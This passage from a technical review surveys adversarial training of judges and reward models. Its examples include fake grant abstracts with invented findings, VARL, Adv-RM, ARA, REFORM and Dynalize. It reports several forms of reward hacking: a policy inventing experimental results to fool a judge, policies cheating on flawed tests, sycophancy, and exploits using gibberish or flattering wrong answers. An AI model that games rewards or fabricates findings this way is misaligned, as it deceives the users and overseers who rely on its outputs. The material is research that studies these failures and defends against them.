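The last experiment used the titles and abstracts of about 20,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A 32-billion-parameter policy wrote an abstract from each title, and the judge had 235 billion parameters. Bou and colleagues then showed evaluators a title with one real and one generated abstract and asked which was generated. The fooling rate is how often evaluators picked the real abstract, so guessing gives 50%. The human evaluators all had or were working toward a PhD in a biomedical field.

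| Writer of the generated abstract | Human experts fooled | Language-model judges fooled (average of five) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 44% | 4% or less |
| Policy fine-tuned on real abstracts | – | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |
| Policy trained with RAL | 55% | 35% |

The human result of 55% has a margin of nine points, so it is consistent with guessing. But the untrained policy already fooled people 44% of the time, so the human test gives only weak evidence that training helped. The change was much larger with the language-model judges, though they could still identify the generated abstract about two-thirds of the time.

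A high fooling rate doesn't mean an abstract is better. The three commercial models fooled people less often than the untrained policy, although they are more capable. They also weren't trained on this collection of abstracts, while RAL's policy trained for thousands of steps to produce text that resembles it.

This experiment offers the best evidence that a judge can learn more than surface cues. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on replayed ones stayed high. This suggests that the policy found new ways to fool the judge and that the judge could still detect the old ones. Bou and colleagues read a sample and report that later abstracts had more coherent arguments, with hypotheses based on preliminary findings and experiments proposed to rule out other explanations.

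### Resemblance against truth

The policy was given only a title, so it had no preliminary findings to report. For a grant on acute kidney injury, it still wrote that a new nanomedicine had protected mice better than bardoxolone methyl, which it described as the most advanced kidney-protecting drug candidate in clinical development. The abstract fooled all five language-model judges and most of the human experts.

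Suppose that 70% of real abstracts report preliminary findings and 20% of the policy's abstracts do. The ideal judge scores an abstract with findings 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2) = 0.78 and one without them 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.8) = 0.27, so inventing a finding nearly triples the reward. The judge can't penalize the invention because it receives only the title and the text, and an invented finding can read exactly like a real one.

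This problem would remain even without false negatives. If every reference were truthful and every policy abstract were bad, the judge would still reward invented findings until the policy reported findings as often as scientists do.

The underlying difficulty is that scientists have information that the policy lacks. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one, so recordings of the expert show a prize every time. A model trained on the recordings, but not given the prize's location, has to pick a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%, because it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which carries no information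 about what was already in the box. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) applies similar reasoning to language models, whose training text comes from people who relied partly on information that the models lack.

A preliminary finding in the policy's abstract, unlike one in a scientist's, is not evidence for the hypothesis that follows or for anything else, yet the proposed experiments build on it. Bou and colleagues noticed that late in training the policy's reasoning also began to argue from such findings to hypotheses.

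Rewarding false statements can also make a model more likely to repeat them. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models on knowledge questions with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer. They then collected false statements from reasoning that had earned a reward by reaching a correct answer. In multiple-choice tests, the models' recall of these statements rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false statements from questions outside the training data. Recall rose almost as much for statements that the model had retracted in the same reasoning. RAL could have a similar effect, since it rewards text in which the false claim is part of the answer, but the experiment didn't include a judge that scores resemblance.

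Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the policy and the judge. The judge could then learn that reference abstracts agree with those results, and give lower scores to abstracts that don't.

### Multiplying the judge's score by an exact check

Where a program can check part of the task, resemblance doesn't have to stand in for correctness. Damani and colleagues use

reward = exact check × evaluator's probability that a human wrote the output

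in a method called VARL, short for Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning. A wrong answer earns zero however human it looks. They use the probability because it stays between 0 and 1. The log-odds score has no limits, which makes training noisy, and its average over the policy's outputs is never positive when the evaluator is ideal. Multiplying by it could penalize a policy for being correct more often.

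Multiplying also works better than adding when the check has a flaw. The scores below are invented for illustration:

| Output | Flawed check | Evaluator | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheat that passes the check | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Honest attempt that fails | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Cheating gets twice the reward of an honest failure with the sum, but almost no reward with the product. In a group without any correct solutions, ordinary GRPO would still exaggerate the difference between 0.02 and 0 by dividing by the standard deviation, but Damani and colleagues leave out that division. In their tests, adding worked about as well as multiplying on bug fixing but much worse on Countdown-Code.

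On Countdown-Code, VARL's policy cheated in 1% of its answers. Policies that were fine-tuned and then trained on the flawed check alone cheated in more than 96%, even with a stronger KL penalty. Damani and colleagues point out that the penalty compares outputs token by token, and a cheating answer can contain most of the same tokens as an honest one.

VARL also raised accuracy on bug fixing from 50% to 65% while keeping the edits about as small as human ones. Training on the unit tests alone gave similar accuracy, but the policy rewrote whole programs. For stories, VARL used a language model's preference in place of the exact check and raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the preference alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones.

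Bou and colleagues' results suggest that an exact check can partly make up for a small judge. Adding the check to a judge the same size as the policy raised the score from 0.861 to 0.925 on multiplication and from 0.718 to 0.854 on Countdown-Code. It made almost no difference on chemical formulas, and no program can check whether a laboratory ran the mouse experiment an abstract describes.

### Limiting the evaluator to a few readable features

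Wiliński and colleagues restrict what the evaluator can compare. Their method is PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations). Its evaluator is the small classifier over eight named features from the opening experiment on answer length. A developer can read the classifier's weights, which is how Wiliński and colleagues traced the frozen evaluator's failure to length.

The table shows how often the trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct beat its original version. The last column uses demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2 on a different set of prompts.

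| Training | 4,000 GPT-5.1 answers | 500 GPT-5.1 answers | 4,000 DeepSeek answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% | 56.1% |
| PARED without fine-tuning | 72.1% | 64.6% | 71.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% | 66.6% |

PARED applied after fine-tuning did better than fine-tuning alone in all three settings. On the first set, it also beat DPO, which reached 82.0% after the same fine-tuning. With the DeepSeek answers, however, PARED without fine-tuning had the highest win rate.

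The gains after fine-tuning don't seem to come from resembling the demonstrations more closely. In all the runs that started from a fine-tuned model, the policy's features moved farther from those of the demonstrations. With the 4,000 GPT-5.1 answers, for example, a standard measure of the distance between the two distributions rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236, even though the judge preferred the policy's answers more often.

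The classifier uses the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products. Once the averages of all these match between the two sources, it can do no better than chance, and any other difference between the sources goes unrewarded. Wiliński and colleagues accept that PARED can't recover behavior the features don't show. For grant abstracts, this limitation would remove most of the reward for inventing findings, as long as no feature recorded whether an abstract reported findings. It wouldn't penalize invention either, unless a feature measured whether claims were true, and then the developer would again need a way to check them.

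### Memorizing the positives

A large evaluator can also memorize a fixed set of positives. Researchers had encountered this problem years earlier in adversarial networks trained on images. Karras and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* that a discriminator with too few real images learns to recognize those particular images. It then starts to score other real images like generated ones, its feedback to the generator becomes meaningless, and training diverges. This happens sooner with less data.

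They measured the overfitting with images held out of training:

r = (mean score of training images − mean score of held-out images) / (mean score of training images − mean score of generated images)

If the discriminator's average score is 3 for training images, 0 for held-out images and −1 for generated images, r is 0.75. An r of 0 means there is no overfitting, and an r of 1 means the discriminator gives unseen real images the same average score as generated ones. Xu and Denil found the same sign of overfitting in their robot evaluator, which rejected more and more of the expert's new recordings.

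Karras and colleagues' remedy is to show the discriminator only altered images, both real and generated, using random changes such as flips and color shifts. Training adjusts how often the changes occur according to the measured overfitting. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) explains that the changes also apply when the generator trains, which keeps it from copying them. A smaller discriminator still overfit and generally made the images worse, so shrinking RAL's judge might not prevent memorization either.

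In RAL's grant experiment, the judge has many chances to memorize the references. Each step uses 64 titles with 16 new policy abstracts each, plus 512 replayed ones, and includes the reference for every policy abstract. After 2,100 steps, around the time of the published examples, the judge could have trained on each reference about 160 times, minus the updates the gate skipped. The gate limits memorization somewhat, because it pauses training when the judge becomes very accurate, as it would after memorizing the references.

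For arithmetic, memorization could even help. A judge that has memorized the product for each of 20,000 problems can check answers to those problems exactly, and the policy can learn to multiply from its rewards. Larger models tend to memorize more easily, which might partly explain why larger judges worked better. Testing the judge on problems outside its training data would show whether it had learned to recognize correct products in general or had only memorized the ones in its data.

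The same test would work for grant abstracts, using the real abstracts for the 128 titles that Bou and colleagues held out. They report the judge's accuracy on current and replayed data. That accuracy could be high either because the judge has learned what grant abstracts have in common or because it has memorized its training examples.

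## Adv-RM: negatives found by attacking the reward model

In most of the cases so far, the negatives are whatever the policy writes. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA train a separate attacker to find them. Their method, Adv-RM, is for reward models that learn from human preferences and then stay frozen while the policy trains. Only answers that the reward model seems to score too highly become negatives, and the policy's ordinary answers go into the data as good examples. This prevents ordinary good answers from being mislabeled as negatives, but a good answer from the attacker can still be mislabeled because nobody checks the attacks before labeling them.

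### How the attacker finds negatives

The attacker is a language model that trains against two reward models. One is the target, and the other gives a second opinion. Both sets of scores are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Bukharin and colleagues first considered rewarding the attacker for any gap between the two scores. But the two models might both like an answer and differ only in how much, so they use

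attack reward = target's score − λ × second model's score

They chose λ from 8, 10 and 12, so the attacker gains far more by lowering the second score than by raising the first. The formula applies only if the target scores the answer above its average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Any other answer gets a much lower reward.

One round of Adv-RM goes like this:

1. Train the attacker with reinforcement learning and collect the answers it writes along the way.
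2. Keep an answer if the target scores it above the ordinary average and its disagreement, as measured by the formula above, has a z-score over 1.96. The z-score is the number of standard deviations above the mean for ordinary answers.
3. Pair each attack with an ordinary answer that the target also scores above average. The ordinary answer is labeled "chosen" and the attack "rejected".
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the human preference data and train a new reward model from scratch with the pairwise loss.
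5. Attack the new reward model.

If disagreement followed a bell curve, about 2.5% of ordinary answers would pass the z-score test. The filters used in search discard negatives that score close to a known positive, because they are probably correct. Adv-RM instead keeps high-scoring negatives if the second model gives them a low score.

To measure how well this works, Bukharin and colleagues let a 70-billion-parameter reward model stand in for true quality and trained two smaller reward models on its judgments. An attack succeeded if the target scored it above average while the large model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. They then removed parts of the method:

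| Version of the attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Full method | 92.9% |
| Without the filter | 73.3% |
| Equal weight on both reward models | 16.4% |
| Without the threshold on the target's score | 0% |

The third row suggests that disagreement alone is a poor way to find bad answers. Most of the method's success comes from searching for answers that the second model scores very low, so that model's scores effectively determine which answers count as bad.

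### What retraining achieved

Policies trained with the new reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary ones, as measured by several judge models. In the test with the large reward model as the standard, the policy's best quality rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality fell less afterward. A developer who could stop training when quality peaked would therefore gain little, but developers can't identify that point without a reliable measure of quality.

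After the change, the score on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, rose only from 83.3 to 84.0. The researchers had also used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to keep. A benchmark of ordinary answers provides little information about exploits that appear only under optimization.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found a clearer case of the same mismatch. Their strongest adversarial training made a reward model slightly worse on ordinary preference data, but policies trained with it drifted less from their starting point than policies trained with the ordinary reward model. A judge also preferred their answers, by 46.5% to 42.5% in one setting and 45.8% to 38.9% in another.

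Adv-RM takes a lot of compute. Ordinary training took 224 GPU-hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM trains a new attacker and a new reward model, which together take about 224 more, so two rounds bring the total to 672.

### Why more attacks made things worse

About 1,000 attacks gave the best policy, and adding more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks are too similar, so the reward model overfits to them. They didn't measure how varied the attacks were or test a more varied set of the same size.

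Their examples make the explanation plausible, though. Each of the three leading reward models they attacked had its own weakness. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and its 340-billion-parameter model accepted answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed against the others. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on whatever trick works, so a reward model may learn little from the five-thousandth attack that it didn't learn from the first thousand.

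Mislabeled attacks are another possible cause, but probably not the main one here. The researchers varied the number of attacks in the setting where the large reward model defined quality, and nearly all the attacks they checked there were bad by that standard. A shortcut based on the answer's source fits the result better. Every mined pair contains one ordinary answer and one from the attacker, so a reward model can get all the pairs right by recognizing the attacker's habits. With more pairs, this shortcut makes up more of what the model learns.

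Gains also stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked. The reward model may still have had errors, because the attack needs an answer that the target model scores high and the second model scores low, so it can't find errors that both models share.

### How many of the labels are wrong

Bukharin and colleagues justify the labels by arguing that answers far from the reward model's training data are likely to be poor. Detectors trained only on good examples make the same assumption. To test it, Bukharin's team compared disagreement with the large reward model's scores. The correlation was −0.70 among attacks, so more disagreement went with lower quality, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers.

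The paper concludes that disagreement is informative only when it is high. But the two groups differ in more than disagreement, because the attacker was trained to write answers that a reward model would give very low scores. The correlation among attacks therefore doesn't rule out good but unusual answers with equally high disagreement. The paper also uses one symbol for both the plain gap between the scores and the weighted version, so it is unclear which one the correlations describe.

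For the three leading reward models, people and two language models judged whether each attack was really worse than the answer it was paired with:

| Target | Confirmed by people | Confirmed by DeepSeek-R1 | Confirmed by Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| NVIDIA, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| NVIDIA, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

If 1,000 mined pairs were like the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, people would fail to confirm about 170 of the labels, DeepSeek-R1 about 290 and Llama about 760. These are upper limits on the number of attacks that were better than the answers they were paired with, because people could call two answers equally good and a language model's judgment counted only if it stayed the same when the answers swapped places. Llama also rarely confirmed the labels when other methods attacked the same model, so it may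 have overlooked the gibberish. I trust the human figure most, but it comes from only 50 pairs and has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

The unconfirmed share, 17%, is close to what remained after the best filtering in search. We don't know whether it holds for the pairs that Adv-RM trained on, because those came from attacks on smaller reward models and nobody published human judgments of them.

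Each wrong label can also have a large effect because, as in search, high-scoring negatives dominate training. If a reward model scores a good answer labeled "rejected" 2 points above the chosen one, that pair counts about seven times as much as one the model already ranks correctly by 2 points. Training from scratch removes this difference at first, because the new model doesn't yet favor either answer, but the difference returns if the model learns to score answers as the old one did.

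### Errors that both reward models share

A simplified case shows what the attacker can and can't detect. Suppose λ is 10 and the target gives four answers the same score:

| Answer | Target's score | Second model's score | Attack reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and ordinary | 1 | 1 | −9 | Not mined |
| Good but unusual | 1 | −3 | 31 | False negative |
| Gibberish | 1 | −3 | 31 | Correctly mined |
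| Wrong but flattering | 1 | 1 | −9 | Missed |

The attacker gets the same reward for the gibberish as for the good but unusual answer, and an equally low reward for the flattering answer and the ordinary one.

Suppose the target gives high scores to 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the second model gives low scores to 18 of the good ones and 80 of the bad ones. Mining finds 98 negatives, 18% of them false. If retraining works completely, the target learns to score all 98 low. The two models then agree on all 1,000 answers and the attack finds nothing more, but 20 bad answers still score high and 18 good ones now score low. When an attack stops working, it is a sign that the two models agree, but only an outside judge can tell whether they are right.

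Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this limit applies to any number of evaluators. Each evaluator's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. If the quality were higher by some amount and every evaluator's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change, so no analysis of the scores can distinguish the two cases. For example, if two models both give the flattering answer a 1, its quality could be 1 with no errors, or −2 with both models scoring it 3 too high.

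Adding evaluators helps less than their number suggests. If J evaluators have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores is as good as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Two evaluators with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.1. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests with real reward models, a panel of four was worth about 1.5.

Policies do find errors that reward models share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), an earlier study of averaging reward models, describes five exploits that every model in the group rewarded. In one, answers doubled in length because all the models scored longer answers higher. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the combined judgment of several models first improved at grade-school math. Later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had found patterns of wrong reasoning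 that most of the models accepted.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared Adv-RM with their own method, ARA, in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. Using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, they measured how often a policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed (sycophancy) and how often it cheated on programming tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Cheating on tests |
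|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on ARA's attacks | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM substantially reduced both problems but left much more of them than ARA did. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models had learned from the same data. This explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it separately.

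ARA leaves the reward model frozen and trains a second network, the auditor, to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activity. It then scales down the reward according to the auditor's estimate of whether an answer is genuine. The attacks come from a policy trained to score highly while evading the auditor. Beigi and colleagues recognize that some of these high-scoring answers are good and that labeling them all as exploits would add noise. They keep an attack as a negative if it scores above the human-preferred answer and if, in the reward model's internal representation, it differs from the rejected answer in a different direction than the preferred answer does. This filter doesn't need a second reward model, but it still relies on unusual answers being bad, so it could mislabel an excellent answer that improves on the rejected one in a new way.

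### REFORM: failures in both directions

Adv-RM searches only for bad answers with high scores. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) also search for good answers with low scores. Their method, REFORM, alters how a language model generates text, and it needs one reward model and no trained attacker.

REFORM produces a good answer with a low score by starting from a policy trained to follow human preferences. At each step, it considers the policy's five most likely next tokens and picks the one that leads to the lowest reward model score, while giving some weight to how natural the token is. (The printed formula gives this weight the wrong sign, which would favor unnatural tokens.) The answer should stay acceptable because the policy might have written any of these tokens itself. REFORM produces a bad answer with a high score in the same way, but it uses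 a policy trained on flipped preferences and picks the tokens that lead to the highest score.

The label depends on which policy wrote the answer, so it is a source label. However, both policies come from the same base model, as in Sun and van der Schaar's pairing, and the steering distorts both kinds of answer. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check whether a sample of answers still belonged to their intended class, and they suggest human labels as a further safeguard.

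The method generates variants for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, because earlier work had found such pairs to be especially influential. A good variant counts as a failure if it scores below the original bad answer, and a bad variant does if it scores above the original good answer. The method adds these failures to the original data and trains a new reward model from scratch on the combined set. According to the published counts, this added 10% to each dataset, or exactly two variants per selected pair. Filtering for failures therefore seems to have removed none, even though the search didn't always succeed in tests.

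The new reward models coped better on average with wordy, repetitive and misspelled answers, but slightly worse with odd capitalization. Their accuracy on unmodified pairs hardly changed:

| Reward model | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | BeaverTails safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% | 68.8% |
| REFORM, trained from scratch | 62.7% | 67.0% |
| Original, fine-tuned on the failures alone | – | 51.5% |

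With 512 test pairs per dataset, the drops in the second row could be due to chance, but the drop in the third can't be. Fine-tuning on the failures alone left the reward model barely better than random guessing, and a penalty meant to limit the damage only raised accuracy to 52.3%. Mined examples seem to work as a small addition to human data, which is consistent with Adv-RM getting its best results with about 1,000 of them.

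No experiment compares REFORM and Adv-RM directly. REFORM needs less compute because it doesn't train an attacker with reinforcement learning, but the answers it finds stay close to what its two policies would write anyway. When Pathmanathan and Huang let it choose from ten or more tokens, it found more high-scoring bad answers, but they became harder to read. Adv-RM's attacker can move much farther from ordinary answers and find stranger exploits. Only REFORM, however, can raise the score of a good answer that the reward model scores too low.

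### Negatives with a checked or safer label

One way to avoid uncertain labels is to reward the attacker only for real errors. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) does this for evaluators that judge each step of a mathematical solution. The attacker rewrites a correct step, and a program compares the result with the reference solution, checking, for example, whether the formulas are equivalent and the numbers agree. The attacker's reward is 1 if the step is wrong and the evaluator accepts it, 0 if the evaluator catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. Under Adv-RM, by contrast, the attacker gets a high reward for a good answer that the second model scores low.

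Juneja and colleagues also adapted Adv-RM to judge steps and used each evaluator to guide Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters:

| Guidance | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, majority vote of five answers | 48.8% | 48.7% | 69.9% |
| Adapted Adv-RM | 51.0% | 61.0% | 71.4% |
| Attacks checked against the reference | 74.4% | 90.7% | 91.9% |

With a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, the adapted Adv-RM scored 77.6% on OlympiadBench, against 83.9% for the majority vote. The comparison favors checked labels, but it isn't a fair test of Adv-RM as published. Juneja and colleagues had to change both the data and the task, and the two evaluators in their version differed only in their random seeds, so they probably shared most of their errors.

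Tamber and colleagues use negatives that need no check, because the edits that produce them almost never improve an answer. They swap characters or words, or insert an unrelated sentence, and penalize the reward model if the edited copy scores higher than the original. When they combined all their methods, attacks that swap characters succeeded 63% of the time instead of 93%, and inserted sentences raised the score in 0.03% of cases instead of 2.3%. But attacks that replaced words with plausible alternatives still succeeded 97% of the time. Tamber and colleagues point out that nobody had tested Adv-RM's reward models against standard attacks like these.

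### Do good but unusual answers lose score?

Even correctly labeled attacks can teach a reward model the wrong rule. For example, NVIDIA's largest reward model wrongly gave high scores to answers without punctuation. If a few hundred of these answers are added to the training data as rejected, each paired with an ordinary answer, the reward model can learn that missing punctuation is bad. That stops the exploit, but it could also lower the score of a good poem written without punctuation.

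None of these papers measured whether this happens. A direct test would compare how retraining changes the scores of ordinary good answers and of unusual answers that people have confirmed to be good, such as correct solutions by rare methods. The published results are only indirect evidence. On RewardBench, Adv-RM lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 97.2% to 96.1% and raised it on difficult chat from 61.2% to 64.0%, but neither category isolates unusual answers.

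REFORM had a small, mixed effect on the variety of the policies' answers. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled 16 answers per prompt from each trained policy. With reinforcement learning, the wording became slightly more varied and the meaning slightly less. With DPO, both became slightly less varied. A policy can lose variety for many reasons, so these figures are weak evidence of how the reward model scores any particular answer.

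*Creative Priming* (2026) has more suggestive evidence from a related setting. It trains a model to write primers, short texts meant to make another model's responses more creative. When the judge started from a perfect score and only subtracted points for flaws, the primers became "safe, clean, low-deviation" and did little to diversify the responses. Adding a separate reward for deviation made the choice of judge matter much less. That judge used written criteria and had no adversarial training, but a reward model that learns mainly what to reject might have a similar effect.

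Some exploits are harmless in any single answer and become a problem only when the policy repeats them too often. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a counseling model came to start about 60% of its replies with "Okay" during training. A story-writing model used the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. Labeling a single reply as bad because it starts with "Okay" would create a false negative.

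Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model as it is and has another language model look for such habits every five training steps and write a penalty for each one. A judge applies the penalties to new answers, and a penalty expires once the habit disappears from the sampled answers. On a creative-writing benchmark, a policy trained on the reward model alone peaked at 58.9 and averaged 56.0 near the end of training. With the penalties, the peak was 62.1 and the average 60.8. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, but this didn't prevent reward hacking, and adding the penalties still gave better results. A rejected example stays in a reward model's data permanently, but penalties expire, so the policy is penalized for an unusual choice of words only while it overuses it.
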